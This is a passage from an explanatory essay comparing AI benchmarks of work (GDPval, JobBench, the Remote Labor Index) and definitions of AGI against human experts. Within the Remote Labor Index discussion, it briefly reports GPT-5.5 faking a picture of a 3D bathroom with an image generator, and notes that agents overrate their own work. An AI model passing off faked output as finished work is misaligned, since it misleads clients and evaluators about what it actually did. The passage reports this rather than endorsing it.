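Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, objects to the goal itself. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over a worker's task, from augmentation, in which it helps the worker do something new. Augmented workers remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they produce. If machines can replace them, they lose that bargaining power, and income and political influence shift to the machines' owners. People without power may then be unable to improve their position, which is the "Turing trap" of his title. He thinks engineers, managers and governments all favour automation too much. Engineers like a target they know is possible, managers want to cut their largest cost, and the American tax system taxes income from capital more lightly than income from labour.

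He also argues that automation creates less value. In his thought experiment, Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, builds machines that do all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have plenty of leisure and clay pots, but their health and living standards would be far below ours, because most of the goods and services we value today didn't exist then. Daedalus's machines would score 100% if Nilsson's or Mann's measure were applied to the Greek economy, so even a perfect score on an employment test doesn't guarantee prosperity.

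His argument about power is a reason not to build AI with the aim of replacing workers, but also a reason to measure how close AI is to replacing them. A government worried about workers' bargaining power would want an early warning, and an employment test could give one. The measure becomes a problem when developers treat it as a target, as they tend to do with benchmarks, so Brynjolfsson asks for new benchmarks that reward what humans could not do alone. He also concedes that most technologies both replace and assist workers, depending on how people deploy them. A system that can do the analyst's job would get the same score whether it was used to assist her or replace her.

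Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to build their benchmark, *JobBench*, from tasks that workers would be glad to hand over to AI. They object that other benchmarks, such as OpenAI's GDPval, choose tasks for their economic value. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers had rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them on. The duties came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against source material. In one JobBench task, the agent must therefore compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identify the communities at greatest risk. By contrast, the reporter's task that Li and colleagues cite from GDPval is to edit an article from a packet of sources.

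JobBench has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. An AI model marks the results against yes-or-no criteria, about 36 per task on average. The criteria are grouped into chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. On the harder half of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code earned 45.9% of the available marks, the highest score among 36 combinations of model and scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 38.9% with one scaffold and 33.1% with another.

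These scores probably overstate how much unwanted work the agents could take over. Li and colleagues left out duties that can't be done on a computer. They also kept a task only if several agents, over repeated attempts, had together met more than 90% of its marking scheme, which excluded tasks that were too hard for all the agents. Their selection still depended partly on wages, since they ranked the occupations that passed their filter by total pay.

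Choosing tasks this way also seems unlikely to lead to the "enhancement, not replacement" that Li and colleagues hope for. The survey records what workers want to stop doing, but employers decide what happens to the time saved. If clerks gladly hand over the dullest 60% of their duties, their employer may need only 40 clerks to do what 100 did.

### Defining intelligence by ability or by learning

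Other researchers leave the economy out of the definition. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests, and gave each a weight of 10%. On this scale, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. Both were badly deficient in long-term memory.

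This definition avoids several of the problems above. Its weights don't change with prices, and memory counts equally whether someone uses it working in a bank or caring for the sick. It also compares AI with one educated person instead of Nilsson's whole workforce. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the approach highly for stating its comparison group exactly. A low score on one ability can help explain why a system fails at a job, which an employer's refusal to hire it would not.

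But somebody still has to choose the weights. A system that scores 60% on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory averages 54%, although a person with no long-term memory could hold very few jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines how the total changes with the method of averaging. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, the same system gets zero. Davis's warning about tests made for humans also applies here, since Hendrycks and colleagues test AI with the kinds of tasks that psychologists use on people. An advantage of an employment test is that it requires no theory of intelligence, because only the quality of the work matters, whichever abilities produced it.

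In their 2023 paper on levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues rate a system by how well it performs compared with skilled adults and by how wide a range of tasks it can handle, including learning new skills. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. They put autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close supervision. The definition in OpenAI's charter includes both performance and autonomy, so a system that outperformed everybody but always waited for a person's approval might not count as AGI.

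The AI researcher François Chollet moved further from the economic view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at any particular task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two systems did the clerk's job equally well, one after studying ten million completed forms and the other after a week of instruction, Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. An employer would see no difference between them until the forms changed and both systems had to learn the new ones.

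## Matching an expert's piece of work: GDPval

OpenAI tested AI on single pieces of work, because nobody can try a machine out in thousands of jobs. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the company collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and gave 220 of them to AI models. Professionals then compared the results with an expert's work without knowing which was which. The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the professionals find the AI's deliverable (the finished file or text the task calls for) at least as good as the human's. The best score was just under 50% in September 2025 and about 85% by April 2026.

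### Nine sectors and 44 occupations

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, finance and health care. From each sector it took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Retail has only four, so GDPval covers 44 occupations. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

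The researchers decided which work is digital using the Department of Labor's O\*NET database, which lists each occupation's tasks in short statements and rates how relevant, important and frequent each task is. A recent version has 18,796 statements (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*). OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each statement as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by those ratings, were digital.

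This rule is generous enough to include registered nurses and first-line supervisors of police, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The benchmark's tasks are all computer work, however, so they can include writing a nurse's care plan but not changing a dressing. The sector labels can also mislead, because OpenAI assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, which put private detectives in retail and concierges in real estate.

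The people who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer based a request on work from their own career, attached any files it needed and produced a deliverable. At least three people reviewed every task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the launch scores come from these. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task, but half of the published ones take five hours or less.

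### A stage plot for a touring band

One public task is for an audio and video technician. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reproduces the request on its page *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The model has to act as the sound technician of a touring band and draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that each venue uses to position the musicians and their equipment. The request describes each of the five musicians. For example, the drummer sings but doesn't use earpieces, and wants a floor monitor at about the ten o'clock position that plays both singers' voices.

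The model must work out the lists of inputs and outputs from these descriptions. The six inputs are microphones for the two singers, the drummer and the bass player, plus the bass player's accordion and acoustic guitar. The seven outputs are a floor monitor for each of the five musicians and earpieces for the two singers. The model must also number the monitors anticlockwise from stage right. Stage right is the performers' right, so it is on the left of the page when the front of the stage is at the bottom. A model that gets this wrong will draw the band in mirror image.

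The expert who wrote the task also drew a plot. Another professional from the same occupation receives the request and the unlabelled plots, ranks them or declares a tie, and explains the verdict. At launch, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. The graders could still sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

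Turing's interrogator could not demand a practical demonstration. GDPval bases its whole test on one, in this case a drawing, but nobody uses the drawing at a venue to see whether the sound check goes smoothly.

A checklist can omit or contradict parts of a request, and a tester who relies on it will miss faults that an expert comparing two finished pieces of work can notice. Hua and colleagues studied another public task, in which a manager of federal grants needs a tool to assess how risky an applicant is. OpenAI's published marking scheme has 54 points and covers style, length and citations of the regulations. It doesn't check that the tool works for every type of applicant, although the request demands this. It also requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, although the request exempts conflicts of interest.

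### From 12% to 85%

| Model | Score reported | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first when GDPval launched. The February figure comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and the April figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score, as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, features other tests of practical work, such as AutomationBench.

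A model that equals an expert would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count in its favor. If two equally good experts tied 14% of the time, as GPT-5.2 Pro did with the human experts, each would win 43% of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore probably further from parity than it appears. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly past parity, with 60% wins and 26% losses.

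Small gaps between models mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5, but with only 220 tasks, chance alone can shift a score by a few points. The size of a gap also depends on whether ties count. Brand and Burnham report that another configuration of GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. It trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by ten points on wins alone but by only three on wins and ties together.

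All of these scores depend on which experts the model is compared with, and experts now have AI too. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) reran the 220 tasks with GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, and compared its work with that of experts working alone and experts using AI. It matched or beat the experts working alone about twice as often as it matched or beat those using AI. An AI model judged the work and agreed with human experts in 23 of the 32 comparisons where the researchers checked it. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that matching an expert gets harder as experts take up the same tools.

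### How far the graders agree

Experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, then defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and OpenAI's automated judge, an AI model that predicts which deliverable experts would prefer.

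The gap between the automated judge and another expert is larger than it looks from these figures, because two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Experts agreed with each other about 21 points more often than that, and the judge agreed with experts about 16 points more often, so its agreement beyond chance was roughly a quarter lower. The judge, which OpenAI built from GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output more highly. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

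Random disagreement among experts pulls every score towards 50%, as careless judges do in the Turing test, so it can't explain a score of 85%. A preference that all the graders share is more worrying, because averaging nine verdicts won't remove it.

Good presentation may be one such preference. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then prompted it to turn each page into an image and check for faults before submitting. The squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points, although the prompt added no knowledge of law or accounting. A client would care about black squares too, so some of this gain is real. But Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI gets graders to judge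 as a paying customer would rather than by superficial features.

### How bad a lost comparison is

A losing deliverable may be slightly worse than the expert's or it may be dangerous. OpenAI gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to new experts to rate how bad each one was. Almost half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was better. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's version. About 29% were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic, a label that covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or advice that would cause physical harm.

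The 3% is a share of GPT-5's losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a little under 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic failures. The true figure could be higher, because nobody looked for catastrophic mistakes in the deliverables that won. Nobody rated the human experts' work this way either, so these figures can't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the experts.

### From 90 times faster to 12% faster

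OpenAI said at launch that the best models could do GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, but noted that this included only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how the time and cost change when an expert has to check the result.

In their basic scenario, the expert gives the task to the model, reviews what comes back, and does the whole job personally if the work isn't good enough. Let M be the model's time, R the time for the review, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. The expert always spends M + R, and with probability 1 − w must spend H as well. The expected time is therefore

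time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it.

The expert breaks even when the expected time equals H. Setting M + R + (1 − w)H = H gives w = (M + R)/H, which is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Below that rate, the expert would finish sooner, on average, without the model. Only w changes in the table.

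| w | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 467 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 28% | 404 minutes | 1.0 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 85% (about GPT-5.5's rate) | 174 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would spend nearly all the remaining time reviewing its work. Reviewing faster, or knowing when to skip the review, would therefore help much more than a faster model.

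The researchers also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w, and GPT-5's gain rises to 1.39-fold. The calculation assumes that every task is equally likely to succeed. If a model always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, w is 50% and the formula predicts an average of two attempts, but no number of attempts would be enough for the tasks it always fails. However, people usually correct their instructions after a failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

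The estimated gain depends heavily on what counts as good enough. The formula treats every deliverable that loses to the expert's as useless, although most of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable. If the expert accepted all but the 29% of losing deliverables that were bad or catastrophic, w would be about 82% and the gain about 2.2-fold. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of deliverables that graders rate better than the human's, but the 39% they use for GPT-5 seems to include ties. It is close to the 38% that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman later gave as a "beat or tie" rate, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark*.

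The formula's other simplifications may understate or overstate the savings from using a model. It assumes that the expert always starts again from scratch, though repairing a flawed draft might be quicker. It also assumes that human work needs no review, though supervisors often check it. R comes from graders who had to read at least two deliverables, so checking one might take less time. But it might also be harder, since an expert in an office would have no finished human version to help them spot mistakes. Models lost more often on longer tasks, so redoing the failures would take longer than the average H.

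In timings from Zeinali and colleagues, experts who used AI on these tasks took about 23% less time than those who worked alone, which makes them about 1.3 times as fast. This is much closer to the formula's modest gains than to a 90-fold speed-up.

The formula's most serious omission is the cost of a rare disaster. It assumes the reviewer catches every mistake, so a wrong diagnosis adds only the time needed to redo the work. Suppose reviewers miss one catastrophic mistake in ten. GPT-5 makes such a mistake in about one task in 55, so one would slip through about every 550 tasks. The same calculation in dollars gives an average saving of about $55 per task, or about $30,000 over those 550 tasks. A single missed mistake that cost more than that would wipe out the saving. A hospital could easily face such a bill, though a band with a bad stage plot would lose an hour at most. A fair comparison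 would also subtract the disasters that human experts cause, which OpenAI did not measure.

### Ratings from AI judges

Artificial Analysis' version of the test, GDPval-AA, avoids the expense of expert grading by using an AI judge. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs every model on the 220 public tasks with the same scaffold. The judge then compares the deliverables of two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alternate as judge. The firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins in eleven.

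In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating at 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating was uncertain by about 26 points either way, so there was no clear winner.

These ratings have no human baseline. The scale sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. The ratings imply that Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time, but they don't measure how often it would beat an expert. The first version of GDPval-AA also had no human baseline. Version 2, from June 2026, included one. It placed the human experts' deliverables at about 1000 points, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*.

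That version allows a rough check on the AI judges. It gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1531, which implies that the model would beat an expert about 95% of the time. OpenAI's official figure was 84.9%, even counting ties. AI judges may rate AI work more favourably than people do, but the two tests also used different scaffolds, and Elo ratings are less reliable over such large gaps. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reported that the business professor Ethan Mollick criticised version 2 for its AI judges and its unclear human rating. At the time, GDPval-AA had more weight than any other test in the firm's main index of AI models, but the index no longer includes it.

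Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because testers can replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. GDPval-AA shows that this works for ranking models, but it lacks the comparison with a professional that made the original score interesting.

### How much of the work the tasks cover

The public tasks touch 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for the 44 occupations, or 14%. That is almost five per occupation, about what we would expect from five requests for each. Coverage looks much better in broader categories, with 26 of 41 types of work activity and 25 of 35 skills. But drafting a contract and drafting a legal motion both count as writing, and doing the first well is limited evidence of being able to do the second. The full set has six times as many tasks and probably covers more.

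OpenAI also left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge, on personal data or on a company's own software. Experts rated the instructions for nearly nine in ten tasks as well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions. With live web access, some tasks also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now look up.

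OpenAI used total pay to choose GDPval's 44 occupations but gave each the same number of tasks, so concierges count for as much as software developers. Despite the benchmark's name, an overall score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 85% of the work by value, even within these occupations.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by GDP share or from O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay off best, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. On their own benchmark, which covers only such fields, the best model scored 12%. Their way of choosing tasks makes sense for an investor who wants to know where the money will be, but GDPval, which includes concierges and order clerks, is more useful to a government that wants to know how many kinds of office work AI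 can do.

Neither choice shows whether the work would satisfy a customer, because no customer had ordered it. GDPval's experts based their requests on real work but wrote them for the benchmark.

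## Finishing a project to a client's standard: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI mostly on work that freelancers had already sold. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, published it in October 2025. Agents attempt 240 past projects, such as animated advertisements and floor plans, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at launch. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

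### Where the projects came from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients advertise jobs, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site. The researchers collected 550 projects this way and discarded more than half. They then added a few dozen from other sources, mainly people who had put their work online.

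Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, but some took over 100, which raises the mean to 28.9. The median price was $200 and the mean $633. The projects together cost $143,991 for more than 6,000 hours of work, or less than $24 an hour.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that is physical, needs a team or depends on contact with the client. They also left out work that judges can't assess on the spot, such as improving a website's position in search results. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers can't train models on them.

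### A ring with a different stone

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a project in which a client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (roughly rectangular) stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone (a narrow oval with pointed ends). The freelancer received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

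An agent must take the measurements from the table, rebuild the band to match the photograph and design a setting for a stone of a different shape. It must then produce the pictures from the finished model, so that all the files show the same ring. A judge who looked only at the pictures could miss flaws in how the model was made.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape that the Center called low-effort. No client would have accepted the ring as finished work. The same was true of Fable 5's one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company and its plans for a redesigned bathroom.

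### How the judges decide

Three judges compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as good a response to the brief as the professional's, or acceptable and better. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is judged acceptable and at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional. They told the judges to allow the AI the same small flaws and omissions as the human. Judges had up to 20 minutes for each comparison and took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because they could stop once they found a fatal flaw.

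The judges were not the clients who had ordered the work. A real client might have asked for sturdier prongs and accepted the second version, but the agents had instructions not to ask questions and could submit only once.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because nearly every deliverable failed. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more convincing. They re-examined every accepted deliverable, and two researchers rechecked 50 random comparisons and found no wrong rejections. Those 50 cases are still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best launch score. So the agents clearly failed at most of the work in 2025, but their exact scores were uncertain.

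### From six projects to 99

The last column of this table converts each score into a number of projects out of 240.

| Agent | Score reported | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
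| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores up to July come from the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

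Many of the failures at launch were elementary. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

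Manus, an agent built by the company Butterfly Effect, succeeded on six projects. These had cost clients $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. They were cheaper than the average project, so weighting the score by value would have halved Manus's result.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* and in Clark (2026), *Import AI 464*. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% means judges had accepted 35 of those. The final score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

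Scale Labs gives no margins of error for these scores. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, chance could shift Fable 5.2's score by about six points either way. A shift that size is far too small to explain its lead, but it could easily reverse the order of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose scores differ by one project.

In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) notes that the best score has doubled roughly every three months. He warns against extending that trend, and the score can double only once more without passing 100%. He also points out that 41.3% is a share of selected projects and does not mean AI will eliminate 41.3% of jobs.

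### Better models or better equipment

Part of the rise up to July came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, agents that operated a computer through its screen had one-hour sessions by default. The researchers allowed up to $30 in model fees per project, but no agent reached that limit, and the average spent was $2.34.

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, plus a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. The agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Kdenlive for video. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own scaffolds for programmers. Both scaffolds had an added tool for viewing the screen, clicking and typing.

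Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the Center also added a critic, a second agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and returned them for revision. The two agents continued until the critic approved the files or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for each piece of text it reads or writes.

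Both the model and the equipment changed between Opus 4.6's score of 4.17% and Opus 4.8's 8.3%, so the rise can't be attributed to either alone. Rerunning Opus 4.6 with the July equipment would help separate the two effects, but the July leaderboard has no such run.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner, because both had the same desktop, time limit and critic. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20, and most of that difference is probably due to the model. Some of Fable 5's extra $100 only covered its higher prices, though some may also have paid for more rounds of revision.

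Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 is even larger, at 56 projects. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, which is not its top setting, so maximum reasoning effort can't explain the jump. A better scaffold or a higher spending limit could still explain part of it.

Buyers care a great deal about cost, but little about whether an improvement comes from the model or the scaffold. Fable 5's limit of $150 per attempt is three-quarters of the median project's price. If every attempt had reached that limit, the 15.8% success rate would put the cost of each accepted project at about $950 in fees, compared with a mean freelance price of $633. The true figure is lower because most attempts ended below the limit.

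Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings, which they call "autoflation", but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For each project, let H be the human price and A the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, with A set to infinity if every attempt failed. Then

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the smaller of H and A for each project) / (sum of H).

Suppose freelancers charge $200 for each of two projects, and an agent costs $150 to run on each but succeeds on only one. The formula compares $150 + $200 with $400 and gives a saving of 12.5%. But a client who tried the agent on both would pay $300 for the agent and then $200 for a freelancer to do the failed project. The total, $500, is 25% more than hiring freelancers for both. The formula is correct only for a client who knows beforehand which projects the agent can do.

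### Why the automated judge failed

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it automatically. The agent opened both deliverables in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center tuned this judge on work by four older agents, adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3% of their deliverables, close to the 3.3% that human judges had accepted.

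It then tried the same judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances, about two-thirds, were wrong. It was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means identical order. A developer could therefore use it to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but not to estimate how much freelance work the model can do.

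The Center says this is because judging these projects requires the same skills as doing them. A judge has to open a 3D file in the right program, rotate the object and notice what is wrong with it, and agents are still poor at operating such software. The automated judge could therefore miss faults that were obvious to a person, as when GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D bathroom.

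The way the Center tuned the judge probably added to the problem. Much of the older agents' work was so bad that a judge could reject it for a missing file or a childish drawing, so setting the threshold on that work shows little about how the judge will treat a ring that looks good but has poor prongs. The newer models had also revised their work until an AI critic approved it or the budget ran out. This process removes only the faults that an AI reviewer can see, so another AI reviewer is likely to be too generous.

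### Why the scores are so far below GDPval's

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of GDPval's comparisons, but in only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. A stricter pass mark doesn't explain the gap, since both tests count ties as passes and the index can accept work of slightly lower quality if it meets the brief equally well and a client would take it. Stronger human competition doesn't seem to explain it either, since GDPval used highly experienced professionals and the index used cheap freelancers.

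The kind of output matters more. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture are among the index's largest categories, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as writing, web search and administration. A model can check a report by rereading it, but to check an animation it has to watch the movement and listen to the soundtrack. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures at the index's launch to agents that could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites.

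The projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, on average, which gives an agent more chances to leave something out. But length can't be the main reason, because within the index the agents did no worse on projects that took people longer.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that the gap also arises because GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance briefs omit many details. This may explain some of the gap, since GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened the instructions. However, Mazeika and colleagues cleaned up their projects, asked freelancers for missing material and checked that every brief could be completed from the files provided. The agents therefore had less to guess than freelancers often do when a new client first writes to them.

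The choice of projects also lowers the index's scores directly. GDPval includes a lot of office work that suits language models, whereas Mazeika and colleagues removed content writing. If a quarter of the index had been writing projects, and Fable 5 had succeeded on 85% of those and 15.8% of the rest, its overall score would have been about 33%, about twice its actual result.

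## Why doing a task is not doing a job

By April 2026, professionals found GPT-5.5's work at least as good as an expert's in about 85% of GDPval's comparisons. This would show that the model could do most of those experts' jobs only if the tasks in the test were a fair sample of the job, doing them one at a time added up to doing the job, and somebody at work provided whatever was in the test's instructions and files. All three are doubtful, and agents have scored much lower on newer benchmarks that drop the last assumption.

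### Work that leaves no file behind

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts gave GDPval's public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented real work. But a set of typical tasks can still miss whole kinds of work, and GDPval misses work that depends on talking to people. In one public task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. Account managers do this regularly, but they also have to find clients, learn what they can afford and reassure them when a delivery is late. None of that work produces a file that a grader could compare with another.

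A speaker on the podcast Justified Posteriors argues that AI may be able to write the report or make the presentation, but that much knowledge work is social coordination. He calls this the "meeting problem". He is partly right. Some meetings exist only because several people share the work. If a model drafted all four chapters of a report, nobody would need to meet to divide them up, but people would still meet to decide what the report should recommend.

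The omission also matters more for some jobs than for others. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" an AGI, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He added that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many. A freelance animator's job is much closer to a list of computer tasks than a nurse's is, so a Remote Labor Index score is better evidence of whether AI can do the animator's job than a GDPval score is of whether it can do the nurse's.

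### Twenty steps in a row

GDPval's graders judge each deliverable separately, but in a job, one piece of work usually feeds into the next. An account manager's quote becomes a contract and then an order, so a wrong price in the quote carries through to the invoice.

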